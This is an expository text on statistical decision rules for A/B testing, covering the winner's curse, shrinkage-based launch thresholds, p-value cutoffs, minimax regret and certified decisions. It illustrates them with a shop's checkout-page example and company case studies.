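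Companies can use a holdout to check their shrinkage estimates, as Goetz-Weiss and Cai suggest. The holdout includes the effects of fading novelty and overlapping launches, which a sum of separate tests misses. A holdout total well below the shrunk total could result from those effects or from an overly optimistic prior. But both totals are noisy, and in the example programme they would have to differ by about two points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

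### Comparing launch rules on past tests

Besides valuing past launches, a company may want to know whether a different launch rule would have chosen better treatments. If it applies each candidate rule to its old tests and adds up the raw estimates of the treatments the rule picks, it may choose the wrong rule, because the winner's curse inflates the totals, some more than others.

The danger is greatest when a rule relies on a proxy metric, a quick measure used in place of the outcome the company cares about. Suppose the shop wants customers who keep buying for years, but launches pages that get more clicks within two weeks. In some tests, the treatment group will happen to contain more of the shop's keenest customers, who click more and buy more. The shop then launches the page because of its clicks, and the page's estimated effect on purchases is high too, even if the page does nothing.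 When the analyst adds up the results, clicks look like an excellent basis for decisions.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, solved this problem at Netflix with cross-validation. For each rule, they did the following:

1. Randomly divide the users in every past experiment into equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and apply the rule to the others to choose a treatment.
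3. Measure the chosen treatment's effect on the important outcome, using only the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each fold has been set aside once, then average the results over all folds and experiments.

If the rule chose a worthless page because of a surplus of keen customers, the page would on average show no benefit in the held-out fold, which contains different customers.

The method has a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because the rule is applied to less data than in practice, which leads to worse choices. The table shows how large this bias would be for the shop's rule of launching any page with a significant positive estimate, again for 100 tests.

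| Method | Average estimate of the rule's total (points) |
|---|---|
| Raw sum | 8.2 |
| Cross-validation, 2 folds | 2.2 |
| Cross-validation, 10 folds | 3.5 |
| Cross-validation, 20 folds | 3.6 |
| True total | 3.8 |

With two folds, the rule uses only half the data, so a page needs an estimate of about 1.39 points to be significant, and the rule misses many good pages. With 20 folds, it uses 95% of the data and performs almost as it would in a full test. Chou and colleagues advise trying several numbers of folds to see whether the answer changes.

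They applied the method to 123 past Netflix tests of changes meant to increase engagement, such as improvements to recommendations. Netflix had been launching the version with the largest statistically significant gain in an existing proxy metric. One alternative applied the same rule to a new proxy metric. Another chose the version with the largest gain in the new metric, provided that its gain in either metric was significant.

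This either-metric rule looked far better in the raw totals than the rule that used only the new metric. Cross-validation showed that the two were about equally good and that both were better than the existing rule. The cross-validated estimates hardly changed as the number of folds increased, which suggests that the remaining bias was small. Netflix adopted the either-metric rule, which Chou and colleagues estimated would have increased the total gain in the company's main outcome by about 33% compared with the existing rule.

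The 33% improvement is uncertain. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the number of folds, so a 95% interval would run from a slight loss to a gain of around 70%. Chou and colleagues thought this was good enough because the potential gain was large and the new rule was easy to introduce. They had also tried several other rules that they don't report in detail. Cross-validation removes the bias from choosing treatments within each test, but choosing the rule with the best cross-validated result introduces a similar bias, so the real improvement is probably somewhat smaller than 33%.

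The method also assumes that the value of one launch doesn't depend on the others. Chou and colleagues consider this reasonable at Netflix, which makes many modest changes to different parts of its service. It would be less reasonable for a shop whose teams were all redesigning the same checkout page. If two designs met the launch rule, the method would count the value of both, even though customers could see only one.

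## How high should the launch threshold be?

A decision-maker who has a usable prior and wants to maximize expected total gain should launch a treatment whenever its posterior mean exceeds the cost of launching it. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that this rule holds for any prior. The resulting threshold can be far below or far above conventional statistical significance, depending mainly on the cost.

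### From the posterior mean to a threshold

The cost of a launch, k, is measured in the same units as the effect. If the checkout page gets a million visitors a month and each extra purchase earns $5, upkeep of $15,000 a month is equivalent to 3,000 purchases, so k is 0.3 percentage points. k includes only costs that the shop can still avoid, so it excludes the money already spent on designing the page for the test.

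Suppose a page's measured effect is x. Launching it adds E[θ | x] − k on average, and rejecting it adds nothing, so the shop gains on average by launching exactly when E[θ | x] is greater than k. The year's total is the sum of the gains from all tests, so using this rule for every test gives the highest expected total. The uncertainty around the posterior mean doesn't affect the rule, though it would matter to a manager who minds losses more than gains.

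With a normal prior, the posterior mean is wx + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²). Setting this equal to k and solving for x gives the launch threshold:

x = k + (k − μ) · s²/τ².

The second term is the allowance for luck, which grows with the noise and with the gap between the cost and the effect of an average page. When launching is free, the term becomes −μs²/τ², which Goldberg and Johndrow (2017) derived in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*.

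In the example programme, s² and τ² are equal, so a cost of 0.3 gives a threshold of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 points. That is 1.4 standard errors, or a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. The checkout page, which tested at +1.2, passes. If its upkeep were equivalent to 0.8 points, the threshold would be 1.7 and the page would fail.

The shop will make the same decision whether it compares the raw estimate with 0.7 or the shrunk estimate with 0.3. It should not shrink the estimate and then require it to reach the old significance threshold of 0.98. That would take a raw estimate of 2.06, which only about one test in 900 reaches.

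### What the rule is worth

The posterior means in a programme are themselves normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation τ²/v, where v = √(τ² + s²). The truncated-normal calculation used earlier for the winner's curse therefore also gives the expected net gain per test for any threshold c:

(τ²/v) · φ(t) − (k − μ) · [1 − Φ(t)], where t = (c − μ)/v.

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives a closed-form formula for the value of an experiment when the prior is normal. The table applies the formula to 100 of the shop's tests, with a cost of 0.3 points per launch. The last column shows what the shop would expect to gain if it believed its raw estimates.

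| Launch when | Threshold | Launches | Net gain (points) | Net gain according to raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate exceeds the cost | 0.30 | 28.6 | 0.6 | 12.6 |
| Posterior mean exceeds the cost | 0.70 | 12.9 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| One-sided p-value is at most 0.05 | 0.82 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Two-sided p-value is at most 0.05 | 0.98 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

The worst rule is to launch whenever the raw estimate exceeds the cost, though it looks best on the raw estimates. A manager who follows it expects to gain 12.6 points but gains only 0.6, because most of the extra launches don't cover their upkeep. Even the best rule gains less than 40% of the 6.0 points that the shop could gain if it knew every true effect.

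Small errors in the threshold reduce the gain only slightly. A threshold of 0.5 would also gain about 1.9 points, and the one-sided 0.05 rule loses only about 4% of the possible gain. A seriously wrong prior reduces it more. An analyst who thinks that τ is 0.25 will set the threshold at 1.9 and gain 0.2 points, while one who thinks it is 1.0 will set it at 0.4 and gain 1.4. Both priors improve the forecasts, but both analysts gain less than they would with the ordinary significance rule, so a prior that improves the forecasts may still not be good enough to set the threshold.

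### Why a large winner's curse can go with a low threshold

If launches cost nothing, the shop's threshold falls to 0.1 points, a one-sided p-value of 0.42. The shop then launches 39 of 100 pages and gains 9.7 points, compared with 3.8 under the two-sided significance rule. The winner's curse is still severe, as raw estimates for the launched pages average 0.60 points, 2.4 times their average true effect of 0.25. Launching these pages is nevertheless right, because each has a positive expected effect and costs nothing to launch.

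The launch decision depends only on whether the expected effect exceeds the cost, however much the raw estimate overstates that effect. If the average true effect is zero, shrinkage multiplies each raw estimate by a positive fraction, so a positive estimate stays positive. If launches are also free, the best threshold is therefore zero, even when the standard error is ten times as large as τ and the raw estimates of launched pages average 101 times their true effects.

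*Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) gives a formula for how much the significance rule loses when launches are free and the prior is centred on zero. If the noise has the same variance as the true effects, launching every treatment with a positive posterior mean gains 2.6 times as much as launching only those with significant positive results. The ratio rises with the noise but never exceeds 6.8.

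Noise does raise the threshold when the cost is higher than the average effect. The next table shows how the shop's threshold depends on the size of the test.

| Visitors per group | Standard error | Threshold if launches are free | Threshold at a cost of 0.3 | One-sided p-value at a cost of 0.3 | Two-sided significance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,800 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.055 | 0.49 |
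| 7,200 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.081 | 0.98 |
| 1,800 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.029 | 1.96 |

With 1,800 visitors per group and a cost of 0.3, the best threshold is almost the same as the conventional one, but with 7,200 visitors per group it is much lower. The best p-value cutoff first rises and then falls as the test gets smaller, so no single cutoff suits tests of every size.

A low threshold also lets through more harmful pages. When launches are free and the threshold is 0.1, about 27% of the launched pages reduce purchases, by 0.24 points on average, while the others add an average of 0.43. Under the two-sided significance rule, only about 6% of launched pages are harmful. A manager judged on the number of mistakes will prefer the significance rule, even though it gives up 60% of the gain. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, accept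 having less control over false positives and point out that most of them have small effects.

### Every rule of this kind is a p-value cutoff

Companies that already use p-values can keep using them. Sudijono and colleagues prove that, for any prior, some p-value cutoff leads to exactly the same launch decisions as the posterior mean.

The proof depends on the posterior mean rising with the raw estimate. When the noise is normal, differentiating Bayes' rule shows that the slope of the posterior mean is the posterior variance divided by s², which can't be negative. The posterior mean therefore crosses the cost at most once as the raw estimate increases, and the best rule is to launch every treatment whose estimate is above that point. The one-sided p-value falls as the raw estimate rises, so using the p-value at the crossing point as the cutoff selects the same treatments. If the posterior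 mean never crosses the cost, the cutoff is either 0, and the company launches nothing, or 1, and it launches everything.

The cutoff still depends on the prior, the cost and the standard error, so an analyst can work backwards from a company's cutoff to the beliefs that would justify it. At the shop's significance threshold of 0.98 points, the posterior mean is 0.44 points, so that threshold would be optimal if a launch cost 0.44 points. If launches were free, the threshold would be optimal only if the average page reduced purchases by 0.98 points and just one page in 40 helped.

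Researchers have estimated the best cutoffs from the test records of three companies.

| Company | Cost of a launch | Best threshold (standard errors) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | None | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Netflix | None | Near 0 | Closer to 0.5 than to 0.05 |
| Netflix | About 9 times the size of the prior mean | 1.64 | 0.05 |
| Bing | None | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Bing | Equivalent to a 0.01% gain | 2.39 | 0.0085 |
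| Bing | Equivalent to a 0.05% gain | 3.61 | 0.00015 |

Goldberg and Johndrow used eBay tests from 2016 that measured the percentage change in revenue to estimate a fat-tailed prior centred on −0.02%. At the median standard error of 0.3%, the best threshold was a measured gain of 0.04%. The average idea barely reduced revenue, so even weak evidence of a gain was enough to justify launching if the launch itself cost nothing.

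The Netflix figures come from one programme and assume five million users per test. In Sudijono and colleagues' simulations, launching at p < 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the possible returns, depending on the number of ideas and users available. They calculated that 0.05 would be the right cutoff if a launch cost about nine times the size of the prior mean, which they roughly converted to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. They consider such a cost realistic for some ideas but not for others.

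The multiple of nine doesn't apply to other companies. In the example programme, a one-sided cutoff of 0.05 is right when the cost is 0.36 points, which is less than four times the size of the prior mean. A company has to repeat the calculation with its own prior and standard errors.

Azevedo and colleagues found that even a small launch cost changes the threshold a lot at Bing, where the prior has much fatter tails. The conventional cutoff is too strict if launches are free and too lenient if each one costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain. With that prior, a moderately good result is probably luck and won't cover even a small cost. Very high estimates are usually real, so increasing the cost from 0.01% to 0.05% raises the threshold by only 50%. A normal prior with the same mean and variance would put the thresholds at about 0.1, 1.2 and 5.7 standard errors for costs of zero, 0.01% and 0.05%.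 Bing would then launch too many ideas at the smaller cost and miss real successes at the larger one.

### When the correction changes which rival wins

Sometimes a shop can launch only one of the pages it tested, because a customer can see only one checkout page. If the pages cost the same to launch, the shop should choose the one with the highest posterior mean and launch it if that mean exceeds the cost.

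Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of treatments that have equal standard errors and a common prior, but it can still prevent a launch. In the example programme, two pages that tested at +0.6 and +0.4 have posterior means of 0.25 and 0.15, so neither covers a cost of 0.3.

When standard errors differ, the posterior means can rank two pages in the opposite order from their test estimates. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Page A's estimate is +1.5 with a standard error of 1.0, and page B's is +1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. The weight on A's estimate is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, so its posterior mean is +0.30. The weight on B's is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, so its posterior mean is +0.74. B is the better choice, with about an 80% probability that its true effect is larger than A's.

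Ranking the pages by their z-values would also put B first, at 3.3 against 1.5, but this ranking can be wrong in other cases. Suppose a third page tested at +0.4 with a standard error of 0.1. Its z-value of 4 is the highest of the three, but its posterior mean is +0.38, about half of B's. A z-value measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, so a small effect can have a high z-value if it is measured precisely.

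Different priors can also reverse the order, even when the standard errors are equal. In the earlier example of two teams, a page from the weaker team that tested at +1.2 has an expected effect of +0.22, while a page from the stronger team that tested at only +0.7 has an expected effect of about +0.40.

Kessler and colleagues measured how much the choice of ranking matters at Amazon. In a revised version of their paper, they used more than 13,000 tests from January to October 2026 for one business metric and more than 7,000 for another. They estimated a normal prior from the earlier half of the tests and used the later half to compare two ways to rank the changes, by z-value and by posterior expected impact over a year. The same share of changes was launched under each ranking, so any difference came from which changes were selected. As in the Netflix comparison of launch rules, they split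 each test's data to keep the winner's curse from biasing the results.

Ranking by expected impact raised the average effect of the launched changes by 19% to 29%, depending on the metric and how the researchers split the data. The confidence intervals excluded zero in three of the four comparisons. Ranking changes well helps most when a company launches only a few of them. With an equal split, the gain for the first metric was 62% when 5% of changes launched and 10% when 35% did.

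These gains come only partly from shrinkage, because the expected-impact ranking also accounts for how much business each change affects over a year, which the z-value doesn't measure. The normal model didn't correctly predict the distribution of the later estimates, but ranking with it still selected better changes than ranking by z-value. This suggests that a prior can be useful for ranking without being exactly right.

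### The case for 0.05

Chou and colleagues contrast Sudijono and colleagues' case for looser thresholds with a 2024 paper by Kohavi and Chen, which supports stricter ones for firms that consider false discoveries expensive. Defenders of 0.05 can point to upkeep, repeated tests of the same idea, and harm that the test doesn't measure. These are good reasons for a stricter threshold in some circumstances, but they don't justify 0.05 in particular.

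#### Upkeep and limited places

The best recent argument based on the losses from launch decisions comes from a simulation in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, by Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) of Spotify. In it, 70% of changes had no effect, and the effects of the rest followed a normal distribution. The researchers penalized each rule for the effect it lost through wrong decisions and added a fixed penalty for every launch, to represent maintenance, more complicated code and the loss of a place that another feature could have used.

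The most lenient rule stopped a test once the expected loss from choosing the option that looked better was small, and it launched about half of the changes. It did best when launches were free, but a stricter rule that launched only 18% of changes did better once a launch cost about 2% of the average size of a real effect. At higher costs, rules with conventional error rates did best.

This shows that ignoring a small cost can lead to large losses, but not that a small cost justifies a cutoff of 0.05, because the lenient rule in the simulation ignored the cost. In a test with a fixed size of 1,000 people per group and the same distribution of effects, the posterior-mean rule gives a one-sided cutoff of about 0.25 when the cost is 2% of a typical real effect. The best cutoff falls to 0.05 only when the cost reaches about 11% of that effect.

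A limit on how many new pages the shop can maintain can also justify a strict threshold. Suppose its engineers can maintain only about six for every 100 tests. The best six are those with raw estimates above roughly 0.98, which is the significance threshold. The last page to get one of the six places has a posterior mean of 0.44 points, so each place is worth 0.14 points after subtracting 0.3 for upkeep. If the shop hired more engineers, the value of a place would fall, and so would the threshold.

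The people who choose the tests may not bear these costs. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) describes a product team that gets credit for the measured effects of its launches, while the owner of the wider service has to deal with the added complexity. If the credit is based on raw estimates, the team can benefit from running many noisy tests of unambitious ideas. Suppose a team at the shop splits its traffic among 400 small tests instead of 100 ordinary ones, and every page with a raw estimate of at least 0.98 still launches. If the extra ideas are as good as the others, the team's raw credit rises from 8.2 to about 105 points. After launch costs of 0.3 points per launch, the shop's net result falls from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 4.3.

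Kessler proves that credit based on correct posterior means removes the reward for noise. But if launches have a cost, the team will still want to launch pages whose benefit is less than that cost. Subtracting the cost from the team's credit for each launch would remove this incentive too.

One part of Amazon's service switched from nearly raw estimates to posterior means in 2024. Kessler compared the five months from September 2023 with the same months a year later, after the new rules took effect. The number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error by more than 30%, while the estimated spread of true effects grew. Launches fell by more than half, but the estimated value of testing rose by about 60%. The 60% figure excludes complexity costs, so it leaves out any savings from maintaining fewer features.

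Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of posterior means. The estimated spread of true effects was also imprecise for some metrics. Another part of the service kept using raw estimates and showed no similar improvement, so a general trend at Amazon is a less likely explanation. Correcting the launch rule doesn't always lead to more launches.

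#### Testing the same idea again

Teams often modify a failed idea and test it again. Goldberg and Johndrow suggest that this may partly explain why a p-value cutoff of 0.05 is so popular. At eBay, 99% of features had nine or fewer tests in 2016. With a cutoff of 0.45, an idea that does nothing has more than a 99% chance of passing at least once in nine independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.45 to 0.05.

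But 95% of features had six or fewer attempts, so a rule designed for nine is stricter than necessary for most features. It also gives weak protection for features that do reach nine, since a useless idea would still have a 37% chance of passing at least once. It is better to pool all the tests of a feature. Goldberg and Johndrow calculate that if the analyst does this and the modifications don't change the true effect, the cutoff for a single test is 0.46, almost the same as before.

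When a team pools repeated tests, the threshold for the next result depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a page in the example programme scores −0.4 in its first test and the team repeats the test. The average of two results has half the noise variance of a single result, so with a cost of 0.3 the average must be at least 0.5 to justify a launch. The second result must then be at least +1.4. If the first result had been +0.6, a second result of +0.4 would be enough. A fixed cutoff for the second test would be too lenient in the first case and too strict in the second.

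Real modifications may change the effect, and Goldberg and Johndrow found some evidence of a small average improvement at eBay. The earlier results are then weaker evidence about the new version, but they are still relevant. If the company has lost track of the earlier tests, a strict cutoff is a reasonable substitute for pooling their results, though keeping the records would be better.

#### Harm that the test doesn't measure

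A page can raise purchases and still hurt the business, for example by increasing returns or slowing down another part of the site. If the average launch does unmeasured harm equivalent to 0.1 points, the shop should add this to the cost. In the example programme, that raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9.

A higher threshold can make things worse if the most harmful pages also have the highest measured effects. Chou and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases engagement without making customers more likely to stay. Suppose 5% of the shop's pages hide the delivery charge until the last step. Each adds 1.5 points to purchases in the test but does harm equivalent to 1 point once returns and lost customers are included. The other pages follow the example programme. The table shows what the shop should expect from a page, before any launch cost.

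| Raw estimate | Probability that the page hides the charge | Expected value of launching (points) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.7 | 4% | +0.25 |
| +1.2 | 25% | +0.16 |
| +1.8 | 70% | −0.44 |

The expected value falls as the estimate rises, so demanding stronger evidence of a gain in purchases would make misleading pages a larger share of those selected. The shop needs to measure the harm directly. Many companies do this with guardrail metrics, and block a launch if it worsens an outcome such as app crashes or calls to customer service. The shop could use returns as a guardrail metric.

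False positives may also harm later work. If a team wrongly believes that a new layout increased sales, it may spend the next year developing similar layouts. Sudijono and colleagues argue that a company can use different standards for launching a change and for learning from it. The shop could launch a cheap page on weak evidence but require a much stronger result before it bases further projects on the same idea. Sudijono and colleagues found little research on how much false positives harm later innovation, so nobody yet knows how much this concern should raise the launch threshold.

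## What if no prior can be trusted, or losses count for more than gains?

The posterior-mean threshold requires a prior and gives equal weight to losses and gains of the same size. But a ministry testing its first job-training scheme has no past trials from which to estimate a prior, and a hospital may care more about harming patients than about missing a benefit. Decision theorists have developed rules for both situations, some far more lenient than a significance test and others at least as strict.

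### Limiting the worst-case regret

The maximin criterion, which selects the rule with the best worst-case result, needs no prior but is useless for launch decisions. The worst case is always a harmful page, and any rule that sometimes launches pages might launch that one, so the safest policy is to launch nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that in the problems it studies, maximin rules keep the status quo regardless of the data.

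Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, applied a different criterion, minimax regret, to randomized experiments. For each possible true effect, the analyst calculates a rule's average regret over the sampling noise. The rule's score is the largest of these averages, and the best rule has the lowest score. Never launching scores very badly under this criterion, because its regret grows without limit as the rejected page gets better.

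Suppose a page's true effect differs from its cost k by a gap g, and the shop launches when the raw estimate exceeds a threshold c. If the page is better than its cost, the shop loses g whenever the estimate falls short of c. If the page is worse, the shop loses g whenever the estimate exceeds c. The expected regrets are

good page: g · Φ((c − k − g)/s), bad page: g · Φ(−(c − k + g)/s).

When c equals k, both expressions become g · Φ(−g/s). This expected regret is small for tiny gaps, where a mistake loses little, and for wide gaps, where mistakes are rare. It peaks at 0.17 standard errors, when the gap is 0.75 standard errors. In the shop's test, the worst case is a page whose effect is 0.38 points above or below its cost, which gives an expected regret of 0.085 points.

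A higher threshold makes the shop reject more bad pages but also more good ones. With a cost of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.7, the worst-case regret rises to 0.21 points, which occurs for a page worth about half a point more than its cost. A threshold below the cost makes the shop launch more bad pages. Worst-case regret is therefore lowest when the shop launches every page whose raw estimate exceeds its cost.

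No other rule has a lower worst-case regret than launching when the estimate exceeds the cost. Suppose the page's true effect is equally likely to be 0.38 points above its cost or 0.38 points below it. This rule then has the lowest average regret, 0.085 points, because it launches when the estimate is nearer the higher value. Any other rule averages at least that much regret over the two cases, so it has at least that much in one of them.

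Sudijono and colleagues prove the same result for a programme of tests with different standard errors. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, calculated exact rules for choosing between two treatments. Picking the treatment that did better was often a good approximation, but not for small samples or some experimental designs. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* finds that picking the highest estimate is optimal under this criterion when there are many treatments and the samples are large.

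### A sound decision with a bad forecast

Minimax regret doesn't contradict the case for shrinkage, because it uses the raw estimate only to judge whether the page is worth more than its cost. If a page's true effect exactly equals its cost, the estimates that pass are 0.40 points too high on average, but the decision can't be wrong, because launching and rejecting are equally good. A manager who launches the checkout page under this rule should still not budget for a gain of 1.2 points.

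Minimax regret and the posterior-mean rule can still disagree about which pages to launch because, as the proof above shows, the minimax rule is the best response to a belief that a page's effect is equally likely to be above or below its cost. In the example programme, the average page's effect is 0.4 points below the cost of 0.3, so the posterior-mean threshold is 0.7.

The next table shows how much the shop would gain from 100 tests at each threshold if it were wrong about the average effect but right about the spread of effects. All figures are in percentage points, after subtracting a cost of 0.3 for each launch.

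| True average effect | Net gain, threshold 0.3 (minimax regret) | Net gain, threshold 0.7 (assumes an average of −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| +0.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| +0.3 | 14.1 | 12.0 |
| +0.5 | 25.8 | 21.3 |

The shop's assumed average can be about 0.2 points too low before the minimax rule becomes the better choice. A shop with a few hundred past tests should know its average more precisely than that, so it should use its prior. A team with no record might easily be wrong by more. If launches are free, the choice hardly matters in the example programme, where the minimax rule gains 9.5 points and the posterior-mean rule 9.7. Sudijono and colleagues suggest minimax regret for new programmes and, as one option, for experiments unlike the company's past ones.

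### How much worse must a loss be?

Both rules are far more lenient than a 5% significance test when launches are free. A strict test might still be right if a harmful launch is worse than a missed opportunity of the same size. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) calculates how much worse it would have to be. It multiplies the regret from mistaken launches by a weight K and uses the threshold that minimizes the worst-case regret.

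K has to be 102 for a one-sided 5% test to be optimal, and 970 for a 1% test. The table shows these and three more results from the same calculation, with thresholds for the shop's test.

| Weight on mistaken launches | One-sided p-value cutoff | Threshold above the launch cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 102 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 280 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
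| 970 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

People sometimes justify the 5% level with a much smaller weight of 19. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) explains that this figure comes from treating every mistaken approval as equally bad, whether the treatment is slightly worse than the old one or disastrous. When the penalty depends on the size of the loss, approving a slightly worse treatment hardly matters. A strict test mostly prevents mistakes of that kind, so justifying the test takes a much larger weight.

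A weight of 102 on losses is extreme, because a manager who used it would refuse a launch that had a 99% chance of adding one point and a 1% chance of losing one.

The required weight changes if the company has a prior. Sudijono and colleagues found that for one Netflix programme, losses would have to count about 60 times as much as gains for a cutoff of 0.05 to be optimal when launches are free. In the example programme, the weight is only about 14, or 25 for the shop's stricter two-sided rule. A fairly high threshold is easier to justify for the shop because its tests are noisy and its average change is harmful. But a weight of 14 is still high for a checkout page, since the shop can take the page down again.

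A large weight on losses makes more sense when nobody can undo the damage. A hospital can stop using a drug but can't revive patients the drug killed, and a carmaker can't take back a crash caused by new braking software. But the weight should reflect how much worse the harm is than the forgone benefit, which varies by case. If the new braking software would prevent crashes, people also die when the carmaker rejects it.

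#### Harm hidden in an average

A hospital that gives extra weight to harm also needs to know how many patients a drug harms, but a trial measures only the average effect. Suppose 90% of patients survive without a drug and 92% survive with it. The drug might save 2% of patients and harm nobody. Or it might save 10% and kill 8% who would otherwise have lived. Even an enormous trial would give the same survival rates in both cases.

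If the hospital considers a death caused by the drug twice as bad as a death it failed to prevent, the drug's net value lies anywhere between +2 and −6 points. Giving the drug to everyone could therefore lose as much as 6 points, while rejecting it could forgo at most 2. If those are the only options, the minimax regret choice is to reject the drug, even though it raises survival. Doctors would need to know how the drug works, or which patients it endangers, to narrow the range.

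#### Launching to some people

A manager may also fear one large loss more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) represents this by squaring the regret. The best policy is then to treat only a fraction of the population, with a larger fraction when the evidence is stronger. With the example programme's prior and no launch costs, a page that tested at +0.4 would go to about 80% of visitors, and one that tested at +1.2 to 99%. This is practical for a job-training scheme with local offices, but for a checkout page the cost of maintaining two versions could easily exceed the benefit.

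### Strict tests as a deterrent

Tetenov offers another justification for strict tests that doesn't require putting a huge weight on losses. People who propose a treatment often know more about it than the regulator, and they profit if it is approved, even if it doesn't work. A lenient test would encourage them to propose bad treatments in the hope that they pass by chance.

A regulator can deter companies from testing treatments they know are useless by making the chance of approving a useless treatment smaller than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, a chance below 10% makes the trial unprofitable. Repeating the trial doesn't help, because the company has to pay each time.

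The lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) give a rough calculation for the final stage of drug trials. With an average cost of $119.2 million and an average profit of $802 million, the deterrent cutoff is 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell 5.5 times as much as the average, it is 2.7%. The profit figure is the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study had found to be about equal to profits.

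This argument is strongest when many ideas are bad and their proponents know it. It doesn't justify a 5% cutoff at a company where running a test takes a team almost no money or effort, because the cutoff needed to deter bad ideas would be close to zero and would block good ideas too. Such a company would do better to stop rewarding teams for results that are due to chance.

### Launching only with a guarantee

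Some decision-makers want assurance about the particular treatment they adopt. A simple rule for them is to launch only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the treatment's effect, adjusted for selection, exceeds the cost.

If only one page was tested, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. For the checkout page, that is 1.20 − 0.82 = +0.38 points, which exceeds a cost of 0.3. If the page was the best of ten, a bound that holds for all ten at once is 2.57 standard errors below the estimate, or −0.08 points, which is less than the cost.

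*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) develops a general theory of such guarantees. An analyst recommends an action with a certificate, which is an upper limit on the loss from that action. Over repeated experiments, the limit must hold at least 95% of the time, whatever the true effects are. The analyst takes a 95% confidence set for the true effects, finds the largest loss each action could cause within it, and recommends the action for which that loss is smallest. That loss is the certificate. Andrews and Chen prove that this approach, with a suitable confidence set, can match or improve on the certificates from any other method.

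The launch rule depends on whether the shop counts missed benefits as losses. If it counts only harm and wants to guarantee a gain, it should launch only when the lower bound exceeds the cost, which is a one-sided significance test. If it also counts missed benefits and wants to limit its regret, then with an ordinary two-sided interval it should launch whenever the raw estimate exceeds the cost, at any confidence level. For the checkout page with a cost of 0.3, the interval for the net effect runs from −0.08 to +1.88 points. If that interval contains the true effect, the regret is at most 0.08 points from launching, compared with up to 1.88 from not launching.

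Using the lower bound can also change which treatment is chosen. Andrews and Chen compared AI models by their scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, minus a price penalty. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 had a slightly higher adjusted score than Mimo 2.5 but a much larger standard error. Methods that chose the model with the highest lower bound picked Mimo 2.5, and their guarantee for it was better than the guarantees for GLM 5.3.

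A certificate's reliability depends on the assumptions about what happens after the decision. Andrews and Chen show this with a Seattle programme that helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods where children had tended to do well as adults. The programme recommended roughly the top third of neighbourhoods, ranked by noisy estimates. If families spread evenly over the recommended neighbourhoods, the analysts can certify that the children's later income improves by at least 4 percentile ranks on average.

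But families might choose the worst of the recommended neighbourhoods. Allowing for this, Andrews and Chen can certify a benefit only if the families spread over at least 45% of the recommended neighbourhoods. In the experiment, they moved to 46 of 132, or about 35%, and the certificate was slightly negative. The calculation assumes the least favourable choices that such a spread allows, so this result doesn't mean the programme failed.

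### Choosing a policy that can pass its evaluation

Learned policies, which use a model's predictions to choose a treatment for each person, often fail to show a significant benefit on new data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, propose considering the evaluation on new data when choosing the policy. Their method calculates the best available trade-offs between a policy's expected gain and its expected z-score in that evaluation.

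The evaluation reweights outcomes from a randomized experiment, so it is most precise for policies that resemble the original random assignment. The method starts from that assignment and shifts people toward the treatment that seems better for them. With two treatments, it shifts each person's assignment probabilities in proportion to the expected benefit divided by the variance of its estimate, until one treatment is certain. People whose benefits are hard to measure stay closer to the original assignment, so they add less noise to the evaluation.

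Suppose half of the shop's visitors are regulars and half are new. The new page seems to add 0.5 points for both groups, but the standard error is 0.2 for regulars and 1.0 for new visitors. In the test, half of each group saw each page. The table compares three policies with that even split.

| Share of regulars who get the new page | Share of newcomers who get it | Expected gain (points) | Expected z-score |
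|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 62% | 0.16 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 52% | 0.13 | 2.55 |

The last policy has the highest possible z-score but only about half the first policy's expected gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that, among the policies with the best trade-offs, any increase in expected gain lowers the z-score.

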